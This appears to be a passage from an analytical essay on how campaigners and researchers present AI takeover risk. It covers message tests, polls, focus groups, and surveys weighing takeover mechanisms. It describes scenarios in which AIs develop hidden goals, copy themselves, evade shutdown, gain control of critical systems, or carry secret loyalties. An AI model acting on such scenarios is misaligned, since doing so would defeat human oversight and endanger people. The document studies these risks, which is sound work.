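Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups who will respond to messages about AI risk and take civic action. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They all assume the public needs mobilizing and regard extinction as a real danger, so their advice is an unusual kind of persuasive selection. They tell people who fear a takeover to hold back every takeover mechanism, at least at first. Doing so isn't dishonest if those people also care about jobs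 and children.

### A trial that put the environment first

Extinction also came last in a British trial, but a different argument came first. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 people, according to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, gives some of the scores on the trial's index of willingness to act.

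| Theme | American message test | British trial |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not included | 100 |
| Jobs | First of six | 58 |
| Children | Second of six | Not included |
| Relationships | Not included | 38 |
| Extinction | Last of six | 14 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team left out. The American test had no environmental message, so the jobs message may have come first only because the strongest competing message was missing. The two teams also asked different questions in different countries. The only result they share is that the extinction message came last.

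In the British trial, anger, rather than fear, was the emotion most closely linked to willingness to act. More than a quarter of the participants later signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence about action than a choice between messages. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction were less likely to sign.

Social Change Lab set out to explain why many people worry about AI but few do anything about it, which its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, calls a "mobilization gap." The proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the Lab's recent funders. According to the ZNetwork article, this fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organizing around data centers and AI, and the article asks other funders to join in. The Lab randomized the trial and registered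 its plans in advance, which makes the result harder to bias, but the article still uses that result to raise money.

The article also shows how a campaign about local harms can end. Campaigners in Uruguay went to court and learned that a planned Google data center would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google then made the project smaller, dropped water cooling, and went ahead. This was a success for people worried about water, but it didn't restrict what the computers would run, so a campaigner who had joined in the hope of slowing AI would have gained only a smaller data center.

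The LessWrong post overstates the case for emphasizing nearby harms. It contrasts about 300 people at PauseAI's largest protest with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data center in Pennsylvania, although signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest. It also cites the Seismic Foundation as reporting that worry about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who cite their foundation's survey along with other polls, describe the same worry as steady at around 60 percent. Pollsters can get very different answers by changing the question, so a difference between two surveys may reflect their wording rather than a change in opinion.

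The third barrier, the lack of a personal connection, may be easier to overcome than Trippenbach and colleagues suppose. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI helped people imagine how a distant policy problem would affect a day in their own lives. People who imagined a day of satellite failures realized for the first time that their payments, navigation and phone calls were all connected. The exercise shifted their attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by about half a standard deviation more than an ordinary written example did. For science funding, the advantage was only 0.16 of a standard deviation. These experiments weren't about AI takeover, but they suggest that a takeover story might do better if it began with the reader's bank, doctor and employer.

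### Do arguments about extinction change beliefs?

The research group AI Impacts tested eleven arguments on about 570 Americans in four small polls. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, and then estimated the chance again (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). AI Impacts described the results as confusing.

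In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In the first poll, which presented each argument with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Many of the 21 said they found the argument fairly compelling.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates. Evidently, people will call an argument compelling even when it gives them no reason to change their minds. The American message test used MaxDiff, which avoids some of the problems of rating scales but still asks people what they find compelling, so there is reason for caution about its results too.

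The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, which is awkward for ControlAI, whose briefings begin with a list of eminent names. One reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that the experts' estimate reassured most people because it was lower than their own. In the argument, experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%," while respondents' initial estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11.

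The same reader doubted that the starting estimates were sincere, because the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. People may hold such beliefs without acting on them, or they may pick a number because a pollster asked for one. In either case, a campaigner who raises the number by a few points may not have achieved much.

A live event seems to have moved people further. Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after an event on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

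The mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimates, and 6 lowered them. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

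This audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their starting estimate was about ten times AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023. The Harvard question also told them to assume that companies would go on developing AI largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. There was no comparison group, and people who had just heard Soares speak may have wanted to agree with him, even anonymously. Soares also helped write up the results. He and Kestin mention most of these problems.

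Counterarguments reversed the effect in the AI Impacts poll, but the Harvard audience heard several and still moved toward Soares's view. He was there to answer them, whereas the poll only listed them on a web page. If that explains the difference, books and videos should reply to objections as well as raise them, as Yudkowsky and Soares try to do in their online supplement. But neither study tested a takeover story. The talk summarized the general case and the polls used short arguments, so the persuasiveness of the Sable story is still unmeasured.

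### Support for policies without fear of takeover

Voters say they support strong AI policies even before hearing a story about AI risk. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, in which 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure it is addressed, and 86 percent wanted an off switch for the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and the first of these combines two claims, so someone who only wanted Congress to look into the matter might have said yes. But support for federal oversight stayed between 59 and 78 percent across eight wordings, some of which made people choose between two policies.

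Support for a ban was much less stable. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent chose the ban, and 66 percent chose the standards. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore each cite an accurate figure that favors their position.

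*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups that heard a script about AI risk and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. Engagious ran one round in late July and another in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, which included reports of dangerous incidents, government testing and a kill switch.

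So these people could support laws that campaigners justify partly by the risk of an AI takeover without believing in a takeover themselves. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

The script did less well at making catastrophe believable. In the first round, it cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable effect and that people stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering.

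Engagious recommends presenting the subject in this order:

1. Present problems, such as jobs, data centers, harm to children, and privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, as a sign of what is coming.
3. Future dangers: people causing a catastrophe with AI, then people using AI to control others, and finally AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Specific laws that would help.

People therefore hear about AI takeover in the strict sense last, after two dangers for which humans are to blame. Before testing began, Engagious expected that it would need to start with present worries, and it reports no group that heard about rogue AI first, so the tests don't show that this order is best.

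The focus groups also can't show how much of the improvement came from the incident, because Engagious made other changes between rounds. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, and said instead that AI is dehumanizing. It also began admitting that the danger sounds like Hollywood, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is, and the summary gives neither scores nor the number of participants. Still, Engagious's explanation is plausible. Listeners have to trust an executive to believe a warning from one, whereas the incident had already happened.

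ControlAI's list of names may still work on lawmakers, because ControlAI asks them to take a public position, which focus group members don't have to do. Lawmakers who take one need political cover, and famous names provide it even if they don't change what the lawmakers believe.

### The distraction question

Some critics think takeover stories do harm by drawing attention away from problems AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

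*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, run in the first half of 2024. Most participants were American and the rest British. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that was, and how much it would matter.

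The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely than existential ones. The main exception was in the second experiment, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the authors corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was the largest.

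The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further than either, saying that the distraction claim "simply is not true."

Critics could still be right about distraction in the press and in parliament. Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals believed after reading a few headlines, and a person filling in a survey can rate every danger highly. Their study did not measure what editors print or which bills ministers put off. Front pages and parliamentary time are limited, so one subject does displace another there.

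Whether nearby harms distract people from takeover matters just as much for the strategy of leading with those harms. If people who hear about jobs and chatbots become less interested in takeover, the wider demands that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for may never come. Hoes and Gilardi's article is about the opposite fear, that talk of doom distracts people from present harms, but their data could help answer this question because one of their groups read only about immediate harms.

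### Which mechanisms these results favor

No published experiment seems to vary only the takeover mechanism. The AI Impacts polls come closest. The arguments that most raised estimates of doom in those polls described ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people with bad aims, dangerous tools and change that is too fast. Arguments about hostile new agents came next. An argument about the dynamics among many AI systems, the nearest to the competition family, was among the weakest.

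This evidence is thin because the 500 people were divided among eleven arguments, leaving about 45 for each. If an argument moved people at the average rate, about nine would have raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so the order could change if two or three people answered differently. But Engagious also recommends putting human misuse ahead of rogue AI, and the link between anger and action in the British trial supports this, because people get angry at a person more easily than at a process. This gives campaigners a reason to publicize stories in which a small group uses AI to seize power, even if they think a misaligned AI is the greater danger.

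The results are less clear for the scenario in which one AI makes a fast bid for power. This scenario probably suffers most from sounding like a film, and the Engagious groups took it more seriously only after hearing about a real event. Campaigners who rely on such events will tend to publicize whichever mechanism the latest incident resembles.

Gradual disempowerment may appeal to more people than its rare use in campaigns suggests. People worry more about jobs and relationships than about extinction, and much of gradual disempowerment consists of people losing their place in both. In the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, a segment of well-educated city dwellers who use AI a lot already spoke of its effect on their work as part of a wider loss of control. Campaigners usually present lost jobs and AI companions as separate harms that might attract people to the cause, but they could present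 them as early steps in an AI takeover. It is unclear whether that message would appeal to people as much as the separate concerns do, since the competition argument also began with ordinary economic life and did badly.

A proper test would give four groups of people stories with the same length, ending and stated probability, and change only how the takeover happens. A fifth group, for comparison, would read about something else. The researchers would measure all four outcomes, including a real action and a second survey some weeks later. Suppose a quarter of the comparison group signed a petition, and the researchers wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent in a group that read one of the stories. They would need about 1,250 people in each group, or more than 6,000 in total, which is nearly twice the size of the British trial but well below the number Hoes and Gilardi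 recruited.

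## Does the public record match what researchers think likely?

Campaigners can publish only true claims and still give the public a distorted picture if most of them focus on the same takeover mechanism. Whether this has happened depends on how the attention each mechanism gets compares with how likely researchers think it is.

### How to measure a skew

Suppose researchers believe that an AI takeover, if one happens, is equally likely to come from any of the four families of mechanism. Suppose also that someone sorts a year's books, films and articles about takeover by mechanism. The figures in this table are invented.

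| Mechanism | Researchers' weight | Share of coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast bid for power by one AI | 25% | 60% | +35 |
| Slow loss of control | 25% | 20% | −5 |
| Competition among AIs and firms | 25% | 10% | −15 |
| Power grab by a small group | 25% | 10% | −15 |

Skew = half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs = (35 + 5 + 15 + 15) ÷ 2 = 35 points

Halving the sum avoids counting the same coverage twice, since any extra attention one mechanism gets is missing from the others. A skew of 35 points means 35 percent of the coverage would have to move to different mechanisms for the two columns to match.

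Equal coverage can still be unbalanced. If researchers gave the fast bid a weight of 70 percent and the other three mechanisms 10 percent each, equal coverage would have a skew of 45 points, while the lopsided coverage in the table would have a skew of only 10.

The race ending of AI 2027 combines several families of mechanisms, so counting it under only one would exaggerate that mechanism's share. A video with millions of viewers should also count for more than a paper with a thousand readers. Editors might reasonably skew coverage toward a mechanism that a law could easily prevent, or toward one that few people understand, even if researchers think another is more likely.

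Researchers' views are also an imperfect standard, because researchers read the same stories as everyone else. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, modeled its AI scenarios partly on a story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It used AI 2027's estimates of computing power as an upper limit and asked Kokotajlo and his coauthor Eli Lifland for feedback. The scenarios therefore aren't independent of one another, though there is nothing improper about this. If a popular story persuaded most researchers, the measured skew would shrink without the public record becoming any more accurate.

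### What researchers have said

The nearest thing to real figures for the researchers' column comes from an online survey in August 2020. It went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Its organizers asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and to say how likely each of these was to be the cause:

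- one AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world
- many AIs, trained by accident to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough
- AIs pursue easily measured targets instead of what people care about
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic
- people deliberately misuse AI
- something else happens

Respondents gave each of the five named scenarios an average weight between 15 and 18 percent, and "something else" got 25 percent. Individual researchers often had a favorite, and the averages were similar mostly because they disagreed with one another. Every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one person, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 percent or less. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

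The organizers remarked that the scenario of a single hostile AI had received far more scrutiny than the others, although researchers gave it a similar weight. This is early support for a skew, but it was the organizers' impression and not based on a count. Of those who replied, 69 percent had lowered their estimate for that scenario since their first year in the field.

This survey is dated, since it came before ChatGPT and most of the events that have changed researchers' minds, including Christiano's. Its options also fit the four families poorly, because the misuse option covers terrorism as well as a power grab, and there is no separate option for competition among firms.

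No newer survey seems to have asked researchers to divide their estimates among takeover mechanisms. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. These experts judged 24 risks, four of which have some connection with takeover.

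| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 on present practices | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thus considered a race and a concentration of power about as dangerous as misalignment. The differences between the three are much smaller than the uncertainty, since the margin of error for power centralization alone runs from about 12 to 25 percent. The experts also expected ordinary precautions to reduce the danger from racing more than the danger from power centralization. Some reasoned that the companies building AI are well placed to collect its benefits, which makes them harder to challenge.

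These percentages can't be used directly as researchers' estimates of takeover risk, because a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage without any takeover. The risks also overlap, so if a race led a company to release a misaligned AI with dangerous capabilities, one resulting disaster would count three times.

Saeri and colleagues also found a hint that experts' fears depend on what they have heard about. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but all of them picked their top three concerns from the whole list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. One explanation they offer is that people outside a specialty respond to whichever risks are most prominent.

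The answer also depends on which researchers one asks. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 percent of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 35 percent also agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers' average agreement with the second statement was 1.3 on a five-point scale, while academics and engineers averaged between 2.7 and 3. A public record full of AIs that nobody can switch off would match the views of safety researchers quite well, but would be much further from those of the rest of the field.

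### What the coverage studies count

No study found so far has measured how much coverage each AI takeover mechanism gets. Researchers have sorted news about AI by tone, topic and type of risk, but these classifications give only indirect evidence.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected about 31,000 freely available articles that news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to help identify the harms in each article and sort them into broad categories. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also wrote most about these, while right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use.

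Their leading category combines job losses and pollution with competitive dynamics and power centralization, so an article about a data center's water supply counts the same as one about an arms race. Overreliance and the loss of human agency, which are central to the slow route, fall under a category about how people interact with AI. That category got less attention, which is weak evidence that the slow route is neglected.

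Allaham et al. and Saeri et al. both took their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, so a researcher could sort the articles into its 24 finer risk categories and measure how far coverage departs from the experts' ratings. The result would cover AI risks in general rather than takeover mechanisms specifically, but it would be better than any measure available now.

We learn even less about mechanisms from studies of tone. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American news about AI emphasizes caution more than innovation or collaboration, and warns against mistaking this for a worldwide consensus. An article can urge caution without describing any route to disaster, as the one-sentence statement of 2023 did. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed AI professionals.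 One of the main debates they found is over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, which people can argue about without asking how a takeover would work.

The closest thing to a count by mechanism covers a single podcast. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract guests' arguments about AI risk from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026, and grouped the arguments by causal mechanism. The pessimistic side of their catalog on existential risk lists 115 arguments under 32 mechanisms. About half of the arguments describe general conditions, such as technology advancing faster than wisdom, or harms other than takeover, such as terrorism. The other 60 divide roughly among the four families as follows.

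| Family | Mechanisms in the catalog | Arguments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable AI overpowers people | Misaligned superintelligence, self-improvement and escape, a gap in intelligence, alien minds, hostile uprising | 39 | 65% |
| Slow loss of control | Humans become obsolete, AI takes over decisions, dependence erodes skills | 10 | 17% |
| Power grab by a small group | Concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control | 7 | 12% |
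| Competition or interaction among many AIs | Selection favors aggressive AIs, networks of AIs become uncontrollable | 4 | 7% |

If researchers gave the families equal weight, the skew here would be about 40 points, close to the invented example, but someone who thinks a superintelligence is the main danger would see no skew. The sorting also involves a lot of judgment. In seven of the ten arguments for slow loss of control, AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them, and leaving those out would cut that family's share to about 6 percent. Many arguments in the top row don't specify a single AI or a sudden takeover. One host chose all the guests, and because some of them are researchers, the podcast mixes the public record with researchers' views, which the measure is supposed to compare.

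Koçak and colleagues also give a reason why a skew would matter. They compared optimists' and pessimists' arguments about existential risk and found that about two-thirds of the basic disagreements were about causes or forecasts, and only 11 percent were about values. To judge who is right, listeners have to think about how one event would lead to another, and those who have heard only one mechanism can do this for only part of the debate.

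### The case that other routes are neglected

People have complained for years that takeover stories assume too much about AI's abilities. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) objects that many misaligned-AI scenarios require at least human-level intelligence, and argues that weaker systems, including those already in use, also deserve attention. Several later works build on this complaint by proposing their own mechanisms.

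The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligence overpowering humanity. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. People watching for a decisive event could miss this, because each harm looks like a routine problem for an existing agency to handle. Some accumulative catastrophes would not be takeovers, though, because they would not leave AI in control.

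In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they have needed people's work, thinking and consent. A government funded by taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from automated companies instead, that reason would weaken, and strikes and boycotts would lose much of their force. The companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying for rules that speed up automation, and all of this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

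Tom Davidson and colleagues make a related argument in a 2025 report on coups, in which AI is dangerous because it is obedient. Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them may refuse. AI could replace those people with systems that obey one leader. A developer could also build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, or keep the most powerful capabilities for a small group.

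MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* starts from the slow route but does not end there. The essay, which presents its author's views and not the institute's, argues that people will put powerful AI in charge of important systems because it works. In one example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team that checks every recommendation, while the other follows its AI blindly, makes far more trades and earns far more money. To illustrate dependence, the essay describes a hospital that saves 200 patients a week with AI and used to save 100 without it, so anyone who proposes removing the AI is asking for 100 avoidable deaths a week.

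The essay's historical example is from 1931, when the American government considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and Americans instead dimmed their lights voluntarily for one minute. A mourning ritual is weak evidence of what people would do in an emergency, but MIRI reasonably adds that in an AI emergency, people would also have to agree that the emergency was real.

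The danger in this essay still comes from a superintelligence whose goals are incompatible with human survival. People slowly hand it control, which it then uses. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose their influence even if no AI had such goals. A count of mechanisms should therefore list the two works separately, although both describe people giving up control willingly.

Researchers largely no longer neglect these routes, which now have prominent papers of their own. Experts rank power centralization and competitive dynamics among the five most severe AI risks, and Amodei devotes a whole category of his essay to power grabs. The 2020 survey is too old to show that researchers now ignore everything except a hostile superintelligence.

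The reply is weaker for the general public. Even a prominent research paper reaches far fewer people than a bestselling book or a video with ten million views, and Axios' summary of the field for general readers still included only two paths. The separate steps of the slow route, such as lost jobs and AI companions, get plenty of news coverage, but the stories usually don't mention that some researchers see these steps as the beginning of a takeover. So the slow route may be widely covered but poorly explained, and a count of only the articles that use the word "takeover" would miss that coverage.

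### Selection by critics and companies

People who doubt the danger also choose which mechanisms to discuss. One optimistic argument in Koçak and colleagues' catalog is a rebuttal of a story in which an AI told to cure cancer does so by killing everyone. Another is that a runaway AI would need more energy and material than the Earth contains. Both arguments address scenarios that are easy to dismiss, since an AI could take over a country without needing that much energy or material. Each argument came from only one speaker. The more common objections are more serious, for example that no credible path to superintelligence is in sight or that machines lack the drives that evolution gave people.

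Even these serious objections apply mostly to a powerful AI with aims of its own, as does Barnett and colleagues' criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares. In the podcast catalog, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that people's own AI assistants will block manipulation by hostile AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This is a sensible answer to a hostile AI, but it does nothing about slow loss of control and might speed it up, because people would then depend on an assistant to decide what they see. A few other optimists say rivalry among AIs will keep any one of them from dominating, but in the competition family that rivalry is the problem. An audience that hears only these replies could conclude that critics have dealt with takeover in general, when they have mostly dealt with one kind.

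Critics also favor one mechanism, human misuse. Eight speakers in the catalog say that it is the real danger and that AI has no will of its own. This argument could lead listeners to take power grabs more seriously, but the speakers often use it as a reason to worry less about AI itself.

AI companies have a commercial interest in which stories people hear. A story about an extremely powerful AI can work as an advertisement, and a story about a foreign rival gives them an argument against slowing down. Stories about malicious users draw attention to customers instead of developers. Companies have the least to gain from stories in which a chief executive uses AI to seize power. One would therefore expect them to say little about that mechanism, but nobody seems to have counted how often they mention it, and Amodei's essay is an exception. The experts in the Delphi study, by contrast, gave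 developers of general-purpose AI a high or primary share of the responsibility for nearly all 24 risks.

### Explanations other than advocacy

If the record does lean toward one hostile AI, persuasion may not be the main reason. Such a story is easier to write, as Yudkowsky and Soares said of their own, and it suits audiences who grew up with robot uprisings in films. It has also had more time to spread, since Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky described this danger first, and the 2020 survey's organizers noted that almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years.

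News values have the same effect. Each time an AI escapes from a test, coverage of rogue AI grows, whether or not any campaigner promotes the incident, while slow processes rarely produce news stories.

Writers may also leave out details that would help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. This could explain why some accounts of a fast takeover are vague about the crucial step. It can't explain why those accounts are so common, because such caution should lead writers to favor slow takeovers, where they can describe, for example, how a town council comes to depend on its software without helping an attacker.

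Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing different kinds of source. If advocacy is the main cause, the skew should be largest in campaigners' material and much smaller in novels, textbooks and critics' articles. If storytelling is the main cause, the skew should be at least as large in novels as in campaigners' material. The podcast slightly supports the storytelling explanation, because many of its guests had no campaign to promote but still talked mostly about an AI overpowering people. However, campaigners could have influenced those guests by writing the books they had read.

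### Publishing contrasting scenarios together

One remedy is to publish several scenarios together, so that readers don't mistake any one of them for the forecast. GO-Science did this for the British government in June 2026 with five scenarios for 2030. For the original set, made in 2023, it chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. Staff removed the implausible ones, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 edition updates that set and adds labor displacement as a sixth uncertainty.

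Three of the five scenarios include part of a takeover mechanism. In Take-Off, the leading AI develops hidden goals during training. Officials dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race with China, and the AI gains control of critical systems. In Transformation Economy, AI systems are mostly safe, but people overrule them less and less, and human influence over decisions gradually declines. In Open Frontier, AI progress has slowed, but rogue systems still gather resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown after their operators lose control of them. This scenario is a counterexample to the complaint that every takeover story needs a superintelligence.

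Readers of the whole set therefore see more kinds of danger than readers of the Sable story, but the dangers get uneven treatment. Hidden goals drive much of the plot of Take-Off, while the erosion of human influence gets a few sentences in a scenario mainly about unemployment. Competition appears as the reason people neglect safety. Take-Off also describes an American partnership between government and industry with extreme power, but nobody uses that power to stage a coup.

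The choice of which uncertainties to vary can exclude a mechanism before anyone writes a scenario. CFG combined nine yes-or-no questions into 512 possible futures, then discarded most of them. It treated alignment as a less critical concern wherever AI had not automated AI research, so weaker misaligned systems received little attention. It left job losses and rapid adoption, two of the main steps in gradual disempowerment, out of the nine questions because it regarded them as consequences of other factors. It also left out a future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse was more relevant to policy. These choices show that a set of scenarios can involve as much selection as a single scenario. CFG deserves credit for publishing its choices, which few scenario writers do.

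Neither GO-Science nor CFG says how likely its scenarios are. OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* offers four more scenarios, but it mainly covers how far AI might advance or slow down rather than how people might lose control of it. Leaving out the odds makes sense when officials only want to test a policy against different conditions. Other readers may assume that five scenarios are equally likely and give Take-Off a one-in-five chance, although the five were chosen for variety. GO-Science added Augmented Growth, a hopeful scenario, to balance risks with opportunities, so even the mix of good and bad outcomes reflects an editorial decision.

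Publishers could reduce this problem by printing the range of researchers' estimates next to each story. In the 2020 survey, the middle half of respondents put the probability of the hostile single AI scenario between 5 and 20 percent, assuming that AI had caused a catastrophe. Readers would learn that researchers took the scenario seriously but that most thought a catastrophe would more likely happen some other way.
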